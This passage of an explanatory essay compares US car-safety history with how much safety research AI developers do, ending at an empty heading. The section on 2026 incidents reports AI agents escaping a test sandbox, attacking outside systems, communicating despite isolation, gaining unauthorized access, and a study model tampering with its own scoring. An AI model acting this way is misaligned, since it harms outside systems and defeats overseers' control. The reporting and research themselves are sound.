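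Kahane estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,930 lives in 2012, when more than nine in ten vehicles had at least a driver airbag. That is still well below the 12,000 a year that Adams expected, partly because most people now wear seat belts, which leaves fewer deaths for airbags to prevent. NHTSA's official figure for 2012 is 2,213. Kahane's is higher because he estimates how many people would have died without any of the safety technologies, then divides the lives saved among them.

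Carmakers had also correctly warned in the 1970s that a bag inflating at high speed could hurt a small child sitting or standing close to it. In the 1990s, airbags killed some children in slow crashes that they should have survived. NHTSA's test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, which encouraged companies to fit powerful bags. The agency changed the rules in the late 1990s to allow gentler bags, and later required designs that switch off or inflate less forcefully for small passengers. A large trial in the 1970s might have revealed the problem earlier, when fewer cars had airbags.

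### Crash ratings

While the airbag rule was in dispute, crash research also began to influence cars without any legal requirement. The National Safety Council had refused in 1958 to rate the safety features of different cars, but in 1979 NHTSA began something similar, crashing new models into a barrier and publishing the results. Its New Car Assessment Program runs the frontal test at 35 mph, while the legal standard used 30. A car has 36 percent more kinetic energy at 35 mph than at 30, so a model could comfortably meet the standard and stay on sale while doing badly in the ratings.

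Kahane found that the changes carmakers made in response to the frontal ratings saved the lives of belted people in cars. NHTSA's evaluations found no such benefit in pickup trucks, SUVs and vans.

The insurers' institute began its own ratings in 1995. Three insurance associations had founded it in 1959, and they represented 80 percent of the American market, so no single insurer had to pay for research that helped its competitors. At first the institute supported other people's safety work, but Haddon turned it into a research organization after he left the government and became its president in 1969. In its first frontal test, about half of the vehicles were rated marginal or poor, the two lowest ratings. Since the 2013 model year, nearly all have earned the top rating.

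The institute marked its fiftieth anniversary by crashing a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu into a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air at 40 mph. The Malibu's cabin held its shape, while the Bel Air's collapsed around the dummy, and IIHS concluded that the Bel Air's driver would have died. The test shows how much cars had improved in 50 years, but it can't separate the effect of ratings from that of federal standards, which applied for more than 40 of those years.

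Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, is a better example. An affiliate of the institute compared insurance claims and found that collision losses were 15 to 17 percent lower for vehicles that had it. Insurers had the data for this comparison because they had been paying for the crashes. More carmakers then installed stability control, and the government later required it. Kahane estimates that it saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when only about a fifth of vehicles on the road had it.

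### Counting lives by technology

Between 1975 and 2014, NHTSA published evaluations of nearly every life-saving feature that carmakers had added since about 1960. Each compared deaths in vehicles made just before and just after carmakers added the feature. Kahane combined these evaluations to estimate how many lives the features had saved in total.

He explains the method with an example of 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in frontal crashes with other vehicles, in cars with 1960 equipment. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut these deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. Lap and shoulder belts cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, to 510, and airbags cut those by 25.3 percent, to 381. Together the three save 619 people, or 62 percent. Adding the three percentages would give 79 percent, which is too high because an airbag can't save a driver whom the belt has already saved.

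Kahane worked backward from the federal database of fatal crashes, which records who died and in what kind of vehicle. If 381 belted drivers died in cars with all three features, he inferred that 1,000 would have died without them, so the features had saved 619. He repeated this for every type of crash, seat and model year and arrived at 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. According to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, seat belts account for about 330,000 of these and energy-absorbing steering columns for about 80,000.

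Kahane's total covers all the technologies, including those that carmakers installed before any standard required them, and it counts lives saved by state laws requiring belt use, so it is not an estimate of what the 1966 law achieved. NHTSA was also evaluating its own rules. But others can check the method, and when the agency repeated its evaluations of belts, airbags and stability control on later vehicles, the results held up well.

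### Counting lives from the death rate

The Center for Auto Safety (2016), a consumer group, used a simpler method to reach its much larger estimate of 3.5 million lives saved. It credits those lives to the 1966 laws, the agency they created and related measures. Its director, Clarence Ditlow, assumed that without them Americans would have kept dying in crashes at the 1966 rate of 5.50 deaths per 100 million miles. He multiplied that rate by the miles driven each year up to 2014 and subtracted the actual deaths.

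In 1996, for example, Americans drove 2,484,080 million miles. At the 1966 rate of 5.50 deaths per 100 million miles, 136,624 people would have died. In fact 42,065 died, so by this method 94,559 people were saved. Kahane's figure for that year is 17,956, less than a fifth as many.

The full table, in Care for Crash Victims' *Analysis of Lives Saved by Lower Vehicle Death Rates* (2015), gives 94,807 for 1996. The figures differ because Ditlow mistakenly subtracted the deaths of 1995 from the expected deaths of 1996, and he made the same mistake in every row. Correcting it barely changes his total, raising it by about 18,000.

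The assumption that the 1966 rate would have continued matters far more. The rate fell by 62 percent in the 30 years before 1966, from 14.33 to 5.50, and by 69 percent in the 30 years after, to 1.69. Over 50 years, it fell by 82 percent before 1966 and 78 percent after, which supports Whyte's point. A rate with that history is very unlikely to have stopped falling for good in 1966 without the law.

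Suppose instead that the rate had kept falling by the same percentage each year as it had over some earlier period. The result for 1996 depends heavily on which period is chosen:

| Assumption for 1996 | Expected deaths | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rate stays at 5.50 | 136,600 | 94,600 |
| Rate falls as fast as in 1950–1966 | 81,600 | 39,500 |
| Rate falls as fast as in 1946–1966 | 61,600 | 19,600 |
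| Rate falls as fast as in 1936–1966 | 52,400 | 10,400 |

Kahane's 17,956 lies within the range of the last three rows, but the range is so wide that this isn't strong confirmation. A death rate also need not fall by a constant percentage. Some of the early gains came from paving roads and from a whole population learning to drive, which a country can only do once, and the rate had been rising for five years before 1966. The table does show that a projection from the death rate can support almost any number, and that Ditlow chose the assumption that gives the largest one.

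### Roads, drinking and medicine

According to Kahane's study, deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent per mile between 1960 and 2012. He estimates that vehicles became 56 percent safer, which would have left 44 percent of the original risk. The rate actually fell to 19 percent of its 1960 level, and 19 divided by 44 is 0.43, so everything else must have reduced the risk by 57 percent, almost the same as the vehicles did.

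"Everything else" includes the Interstate highways, guardrails, faster ambulances and better surgery. The share of road deaths involving drunk drivers fell from more than 40 percent in 1984 to 31 percent in 2012. Some changes had nothing to do with safety policy. More women drove, and women have fewer fatal crashes. People also moved from the countryside to cities, where crashes tend to be slower. The large generation born after the Second World War began driving in the mid-1960s, which pushed up deaths, and was growing out of its riskiest years by 1975.

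The timing of the fall in the death rate casts doubt on the 3.5 million estimate. Factors other than vehicle technology made most of their contribution between 1965 and 1975, before many safer cars were on the road. By 1975 the death rate was already 38 percent below its 1966 level. For that year, Ditlow's method, with its error corrected, gives about 28,500 lives saved by the laws, while Kahane attributes 3,058 to vehicle technology.

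Ditlow credited traffic laws, safer roads and consumer demand as well as car standards. The 1966 Highway Safety Act also pushed states to run safety programs, so the two laws together may deserve some credit for the fall in drunk driving, which Kahane leaves out. But most of the difference between 613,501 and 3.5 million comes from things that neither law caused.

### What carmakers would have done anyway

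Kahane's total also needs adjusting for devices that carmakers would have sold without a rule. NHTSA has since tried to separate these in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), which covers 1968 to 2019. It attributes 56 percent of the costs and 63 percent of the net benefits to federal standards, and the rest to features that companies installed voluntarily. The total cost, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn, was about $1.05 trillion in 2019 dollars. The benefits were worth $17.3 trillion including a value for lives and health, or $3.7 trillion counting only savings on such things as medical bills, lost work and damaged property.

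NHTSA was less careful in its own announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, which credits its standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths over those years. That figure seems to include the voluntary features. If the lives saved divide in the same proportion as total benefits, about 540,000 would be due to the standards.

Even the voluntary share is hard to interpret. A company may install a device early because it expects a rule, as several did in the 1960s with features on the government's purchasing list, or because a rival has installed it. Henry Ford II warned in 1967 that the first standards would shut down the industry. Ten years later, according to Nader's article for Common Dreams, he said on television that cars would not have been as safe without a federal law. His reversal is better evidence than most claims about the law,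 because he had no obvious reason to flatter the government.

### Did safer cars make people drive worse?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had saved no lives overall. He thought that drivers who felt better protected would drive faster or pay less attention, which would give them quicker trips but put pedestrians at more risk. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to road deaths between 1947 and 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers, and projected it forward to 1972. Total deaths were about as predicted, but fewer vehicle occupants and more pedestrians and other road users had died than the model predicted.

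The raw figures show why Peltzman could reach that conclusion. If the death rate had kept falling as it did between 1936 and 1966, it would have been 4.54 in 1972, close to the actual 4.41. Subtracting Kahane's count of occupant deaths from the federal totals also gives a pattern like Peltzman's: between 1966 and 1972, occupant deaths per mile fell by about 25 percent, while the rate for everyone else fell by only 3 percent.

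But 1972 was too early to judge the standards, because most cars on the road were older than the standards or met only the first few. Kahane estimates that safety technology prevented only about 5 percent of occupant deaths that year, and a projection that can be wrong by 10 percent can't detect an effect that small. "Everyone else" also includes motorcyclists, and the number of motorcycles was growing very fast in those years. Leon Robertson, a researcher at the insurers' institute, made similar criticisms of Peltzman's model in 1977. He later compared regulated cars with older ones and found fewer deaths in the regulated cars, with no sign that they killed more pedestrians.

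Later economists have mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman did. Robert Crandall and John Graham reported in 1984 that drivers offset some of the benefit, but that the standards still saved many lives. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state seat belt laws, which are a good test because they change how protected drivers feel without changing their cars. They found that the laws reduced deaths, with no clear sign that people drove more dangerously.

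Kahane's estimates can't settle the question alone, because his method assumes that the same crashes would have happened without the safety features. If drivers had responded to the features by taking more risks, the extra deaths would appear in his estimate of the risk from all other factors. That risk fell only slowly between 1983 and 2012, from 51 to 43 percent of its 1960 level, even though drunk driving fell and emergency care improved. Kahane attributes the slow decline to an aging population and the movement of drivers to outer suburbs, where people drive faster. Some extra risk-taking would also be consistent with it. But the decline would not fit the view that drivers fully offset the benefit of the safety features, because the risk from other factors would then have risen as cars became safer.

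### The death rate now

American roads are much safer per mile than in 1966, but progress has stalled. The annual rate reached a low of 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014, rose to 1.38 in 2021 and fell to 1.19 in 2024, the same as in 2016. Wikipedia's *Motor vehicle fatality rate in U.S. by year* gives an early estimate of 1.05 for the first quarter of 2025, but winter rates are usually lower than the annual figure. Deaths that quarter were 6.3 percent lower than a year earlier.

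Other rich countries have done better. Safe Home Alabama's *Motor Vehicle Crash Fatalities in the U.S. Could Drop by Half* reports that the United States had the highest death rate of 19 high-income countries in 2013. Its crash deaths had fallen by 31 percent since 2000, compared with an average of 56 percent in the others. The 31 percent must refer to deaths per person, because total deaths fell by only 22 percent. The American death rate per mile has risen since 2013, and the gap remains large. In 2023 the country had 12.21 road deaths per 100,000 people, according to NHTSA's *State Traffic Data*. Britain has about 2.5. Americans drive roughly twice as far per person, which explains less than half of the difference.

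Car standards can't explain much of the rest. Every state has the same federal standards, but in 2023 Mississippi had 1.79 deaths per 100 million miles driven and Massachusetts had 0.56. Mississippi is more rural and its cars may be older, but the gap is threefold, so differences in roads, speed, drinking and belt use could also explain much of it.

The standards also do little for people outside the car. Of the 27,621 people whose lives Kahane says vehicle technology saved in 2012, only 103 were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The Congressional Research Service reported that crashes were killing and injuring more pedestrians and cyclists than at any time in 30 years. It also reported that several other countries required new vehicles to have systems that protect pedestrians, while the United States did not. The insurers' institute has since found that vehicles with tall or blunt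 front ends are more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit.

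## How much safety research AI developers do

GM's figures for its safety effort in 1965 depended heavily on what it counted, and the same problem exists with AI developers today. The companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all do some safety research, but outsiders can't tell how much. No AI developer is known to publish an audited figure, and people disagree about what to count.

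### What counts as safety research

AI safety research tries to make systems less likely to cause harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers never intended. One example is a study of whether a model deceives the people testing it. Capability research tries to make systems do what people want better, faster or more cheaply, for example by finding a way to train a model with half the computing power.

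A lot of research serves both safety and commercial goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came partly from safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017, and it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) links it to dangerous behavior, but even a company with no interest in safety would want to fix it, because a model that only pretends to finish a programming job is a bad product.

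People also disagree about which harms count. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorts research into "safety", which covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems, and "ethics", which covers discrimination, loss of privacy and similar harms. Most developers divide the subject the same way in their published safety frameworks, which concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva thinks the division is wrong. Of the 2,182 safety papers in the study, eight mentioned race and 11 percent mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. This criticism is close to a claim of undone science, since the best-funded part of the field mostly does not study these harms.

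Even work that everyone would call safety is often not research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. Protecting a model from theft is important, but it adds little to knowledge about AI, just as a better lock on a GM laboratory would have added little to crash research.

### Counting papers

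The broadest count comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. It estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, around 2 percent of all AI research. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that period, but the rest of the field grew too.

ETO defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, once people are using them. This includes work on reducing bias, explaining a system's decisions and resisting malicious inputs, but not general improvements in accuracy or efficiency. Staff labeled a sample of articles by hand, wrote simple rules to predict the labels, many based on keywords, and kept the rules that were right at least 74 percent of the time. They used those rules to label a larger set of articles, then trained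 a model on that set to classify the rest. ETO warns that the model sometimes flags articles unrelated to safety.

ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 safety articles with American authors. ETO says these are 21 percent of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly a tenth of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety's share would then be a little under 3 percent.

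The rise from 2 percent is weak evidence of real growth, because changes in ETO's data can move these numbers as much as a year or two of growth does. In the older edition, American authors contributed to 30 percent of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The American count is lower in the newer edition, even though that edition covers a later and busier period. Real output is very unlikely to have fallen, since ETO also reports that American safety research grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. The count probably fell because ETO had improved its data on where authors work.

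Silva used a narrower definition and got a higher share than ETO. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,290. The share is higher because the people who build AI models publish at leading conferences, while ETO also counts things like hospital studies that use AI. Silva's method misses safety work that appears only in company reports or blog posts, and it relies on the model to interpret abstracts correctly. Still, classification errors are unlikely to explain a rise this large.

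Both counts cover the whole field, and universities do much of the work. Carnegie Mellon leads ETO's list with 646 safety articles. Microsoft has 326, IBM 241, Amazon 194 and Meta 124. Microsoft's safety articles make up about 7 percent of the 4,641 AI articles ETO credits to it, more than twice the share for the field. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, is also among the ten most prolific companies, with 93 safety articles. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, although Baidu is with only 76.

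*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared citations and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more for safety and reliability research than any of the leading American universities it examined. Anthropic and OpenAI publish few papers, but those papers are widely read, so paper counts alone can't show that Bosch does more safety research than OpenAI. Citations measure attention, though, and a paper from the maker of a famous model will attract some regardless of its quality.

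Counts of published papers also leave out research that companies keep private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 safety papers strongly associated with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but notes as a limitation that companies have several reasons not to publish, including the effort of writing a paper. So a company with a low count may do little safety research, or it may do a lot and not publish it.

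### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. These are one person's estimates, built up organization by organization. They indicate the field's rough size but can't establish how much safety work any one company does, because outsiders have to guess which employees do it and for how much of the week.

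Departures of safety staff are easier to notice than the total number employed. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. That may have been alarming, but the fraction alone doesn't show how many people remained or whether OpenAI replaced those who left.

Staff numbers may also become a worse measure of safety research as AI systems take over some of the work. Anthropic has had its model Claude autonomously train other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. A company that did this on a large scale could do more safety research with the same staff. But a model can score better on a benchmark without being safer, just as a car can score better on the Head Injury Criterion without being safer.

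### The promise of 20 percent

OpenAI has made the most specific promise of any large developer about the size of its safety research. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control future AI systems smarter than people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Researchers need compute, or computing power, to run experiments on large models.

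The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to questions. When co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

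Nobody seems to have agreed on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year, adding up to 20. The first reading would give the team four times as much computing power. A third possibility was 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The promise also referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company then doubled its supply, 5 percent of the old amount would be 2.5 percent of the new one.

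The team received 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. The figure is second-hand, but it fits what Kahn's sources said. It would also fit the third reading of the promise, except that OpenAI closed the team before the first year was over, too early for the large final allocation.

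Most of the witnesses were unnamed, and some may have had grievances, but they also had reason to be careful because several feared losing their jobs or their shares for talking. Leike made the central complaint under his own name. OpenAI could have answered all of them by publishing the figures.

After Leike left, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, said they would emphasize testing the models the company was developing much more than theories about how to make future models safe. This choice is defensible, but it moves safety work closer to product development, where outsiders find it hardest to tell the two apart.

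### Grades for the companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades nine companies on how responsibly they behave. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, gave letter grades on 37 indicators, using public documents and an optional company survey.

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
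| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades are less precise than they look. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points, which the institute reports as a drop from the previous edition. Another 0.05 points would have raised OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by one grade each. The ranking is probably more reliable, at least in separating the top three companies from the rest.

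The Index covers governance, published safety policies and information sharing as well as technical work, so its scores do not measure how much research a company does. A company that publishes a lot also gives the reviewers more to reward. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The reviewers include some of the best-known people worried about advanced AI, and a less worried panel would presumably have given higher grades.

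No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", meaning preparation for systems that humans might lose control of. The panel found the companies' efforts inadequate and questioned the most popular research methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, because "detection is not prevention". It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop unilaterally if certain dangers came close. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement.

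### When the agents got out

The Index appeared in early July 2026, just before the incidents that did most to change what the companies were doing. That month, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke out of an OpenAI cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In August, METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

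Two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure, Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts. On July 30 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had told the models they were offline, but an outside evaluator's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident was in April and went undetected for about three months. The office argued that nothing in the company's response suggests it would have found the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure.

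These tests were themselves safety work. Evaluators run such tests to learn how dangerous a model is, and here they had switched off the model's usual safeguards to measure that accurately.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. The pause covered the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a much broader halt to training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

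Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. For several weeks it also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic also built software that detects when a model tries to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported this alongside the July disclosures, but it was not a response to them. By the company's account, the move was part of a push that began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Product teams stopped developing most new features in the meantime. The move should not be counted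 as research, because most of the work the company describes was hardening its own systems, such as blocking outbound traffic from its computers by default. A count of staff assigned to "safety" would have risen by 150 in the spring and dropped again by summer, though the work added little to knowledge of how to control AI.

Anthropic also did work in 2026 that is more clearly research, including an experiment on the cause of the incidents. The company suspected that training a model on flawed tasks, which it can pass by cheating, makes it more willing to do harm. It trained a large model on 80 such tasks and put it into simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same tests. The result is plausible, but the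 training deliberately used a high concentration of flawed tasks, and Anthropic ran the whole study itself, just after its released models had been involved in real incidents. Anthropic says that cheating is not the only cause.

According to the same post, by spring 2026 Anthropic was making training environments faster than it could check them, which let flawed tasks through. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Some problems had gone unfixed because human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms.

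All of this is the company's own account. METR has published an independent review of OpenAI's incident, but a review of Anthropic's was still only planned at the end of August.

### Who pays outside the companies

Governments, foundations and developers fund outside research, but the total is hard to work out. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the body that became the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models and does its own research. In 2025 the institute started the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on safe AI systems in 2023, some of it from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

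Open Philanthropy has been the most important private funder of AI safety research. In early 2025 it said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety grants over five months. AI developers have given less. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in a fund of a little over $10 million, and OpenAI separately offered $10 million in grants with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

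These announcements were made in different years, cover different periods, and include some of the same donors, so adding up the amounts would mean little. They do suggest that grants for outside safety research have come in tens of millions of dollars at a time.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding rule that reaches the largest models. Since August 2025, developers of models that may pose "systemic risk" have had to test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They have to publish a summary of their training data, but their safety findings go mainly to the regulator. The Act does not require an outside audit. A voluntary code that goes with it asks for independent testers in many cases, but Meta declined to sign it. An amendment that the National Law Review described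 in July 2026 delayed separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest.

The American rules are state laws that rely on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and, with each major new model, a report on their risk assessments. The report must say how far outsiders took part in the evaluation, but the law does not require any outside involvement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a published safety framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Under either law, a company must describe its testing and can be penalized for not doing what it described, but it largely decides how much testing to do.

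The White House accord of September 29, 2026 goes further on audits but has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Such an auditor could in principle check a claim like OpenAI's 20 percent, if the company let the auditor examine computing budgets and publish the result.

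Neither the accord nor any of these laws sets an amount that developers must spend on safety research. A clause in California's law comes closest to the research duty in the 1966 car safety law. It sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster for researchers, but this can go ahead only if the legislature funds it.

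## Where the comparison between cars and AI holds and where it fails

People who want stricter AI laws often cite the 1966 Act, and people who want lighter ones cite other parts of the history of cars. Most use cars to argue about who should make the rules and few say much about research, so their arguments leave open whether AI developers neglect safety research the way carmakers did.

### Who makes the comparison

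Third Bit's 2026 essay *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* uses the story of Nader and GM as an example of how industries resist regulation. It says companies first deny the harm, then claim nobody knows enough to act, and finally argue that customers will demand safety if they want it. It concludes that anyone who trusts the market to make AI safe should explain why this time is different. In *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore*, O'Shea (2020) wants governments to regulate how technology is designed, and distrusts industries that talk about individual responsibility. Lee Pike, in a 2025 post, wants the law to require "seatbelts and airbags" for AI before a disaster leads to harsher rules.

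J.B. Branch (2025) works on AI policy at Public Citizen, the consumer group Nader founded in 1971. He told a House committee that in every major technological revolution, a lack of early guardrails has multiplied harm. That claim is too sweeping for cars, because deaths per mile fell for decades before there were any federal standards.

In *The Frankenstein Chatbots are Erupting* (2023), Nader wrote that when Sam Altman told Congress that AI needed regulation, Altman meant that the industry should write the rules. Nader asked for what had worked in 1966, rigorous hearings with a deadline for passing a law.

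Ralph Nader's most direct comparison concerns driverless cars. In June 2026 he wrote to the head of Uber, which was backing limits on lawsuits over crashes while expanding its robotaxi business. Consumer Watchdog's *Ralph Nader Warns Uber CEO* (2026) quotes his summary of sixty years of car safety: "accountability produces safety. Immunity produces casualties." decadeseven's *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products* makes a milder version of this argument. The prospect of lawsuits, recalls and higher insurance premiums gives carmakers a reason to test their cars, and it would give AI companies a reason to test their models.

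Lawsuits did little for crash research before 1966, however. At the time, Nader thought that someone hurt by a car's interior had little chance in court. In 1968, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, a federal appeals court held for the first time that a carmaker must design for collisions it can foresee. The case concerned a Corvair whose steering column had struck the driver's head. By then Cornell's findings on car interiors were more than ten years old and the first federal standards were in force, so liability didn't start the research, though it may well have helped afterward.

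The opposite side also draws on the history of cars. Marc Andreessen, an investor and Meta board member, compares resistance to AI with the British "red flag" laws, which required a man to walk ahead of each vehicle. Dave deBronkart, a patient advocate who writes as e-Patient Dave (2024), told a medical conference that cars would have made no progress if people had banned them until they had turn signals, stoplights and guardrails. Both men think people learn to make a technology safe by using it.

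### Hazards that buyers can't see

Third Bit's best argument is that markets work badly for hazards that buyers can't observe. Car buyers can't see how a steering column behaves in a crash. Buyers in 1956 couldn't know that most brands of seat belt would fail Consumers Union's tests. A company choosing an AI system can't easily tell whether it will cheat on a task when nobody is checking.

The essay's claim that every study has disproved the idea that consumers would choose safety if they valued it is too strong. About 45 percent of people who bought a 1956 Ford paid extra for padding. Carmakers later redesigned their cars to earn better crash ratings, which they probably would not have done if no customers cared. Those customers needed information they could trust, and ratings based on wrecked cars gave it to them. The Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies are a weaker substitute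 because they assess policies and disclosures more than how the models behave.

AI buyers also have less reason to care about safety than car buyers did. A seat belt protects the person who buys it, but a more cautious AI agent may mostly protect strangers whose computers it might otherwise break into. Those strangers are most like pedestrians, whom vehicle technology has helped very little. So better information alone would probably improve AI safety less than it improved crashworthiness.

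### Drivers, users and agents

O'Shea sees a similarity between carmakers, which blamed drivers, and technology companies, which until recently blamed users for giving away their privacy or spreading extremism. Altman has defended "lighter touch" regulation in similar terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). He said the world should accept some bad things for the sake of the benefits and "people having the agency."

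Users cause some of the harm from AI, just as drunk drivers cause some crashes. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud is at fault, but Haddon's answer still applies, because the designer can make the fraud harder. AI developers accept more of this responsibility than carmakers did before 1966. Their own safety frameworks commit them to testing what their models can do and restricting them, while GM had no comparable framework for steering columns.

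Blaming the user makes no sense when an AI agent acts on its own, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The company's defense in such cases is that it didn't intend what happened. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout, quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* column, says people often say this when they don't want to be held responsible. According to decadeseven, a defendant in California can't simply argue that the AI acted autonomously, though it can still dispute whether its own conduct caused the harm.

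### Outsiders and access

The early history of AI safety resembles DeHaven's experience. In the 2000s, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, at a small California nonprofit, wrote about the dangers of very capable AI when no large company was studying the subject. Many people thought they were eccentric.

After that the two histories differ. Carmakers sold cars for decades before they took crashes seriously. According to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, developers who feared that Google and others would build AI unsafely founded first OpenAI and then Anthropic. They think market incentives have since captured both companies, and OpenAI's broken promise on computing power supports that view. Still, both companies have employed people to study the dangers from the start, so they never had the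 kind of neglect that lasted until the 1950s in the car industry. If they neglect safety research, they do so by giving it too small a share of their resources.

Outsiders who study AI also depend on the companies in a way that crash researchers never did. Anyone could buy a car and crash it. Cornell didn't need GM's permission to collect police photographs of wrecked Chevrolets, and DeHaven's group could publish its report on seat belts even though the trade association refused to publish its own. But the strongest AI models run on their makers' computers. An outsider can type questions into the public version, but usually can't examine the model's internal workings, switch off its safeguards or see a model that the company hasn't released.

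Some developers release models that anyone can download, and researchers have learned a lot from them. Those models tend to be less capable than the best private ones, so findings about them may not apply to the private ones. The alternative is for companies to let outsiders study their private models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "embedded evaluators" to work inside AI companies. The Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) compares them to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Experts from each company inspect the others' plants. The writer, who sits on the institute's advisory board, says it has made the industry safer and more profitable.

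Nuclear power may be the better precedent here, since outsiders can't buy a reactor either. But American reactors also have a federal regulator that can shut them down, and the writer thinks self-regulation depends on companies fearing that the government will step in. He doubts that the government can still make that threat credible.

### Scandal, law and money

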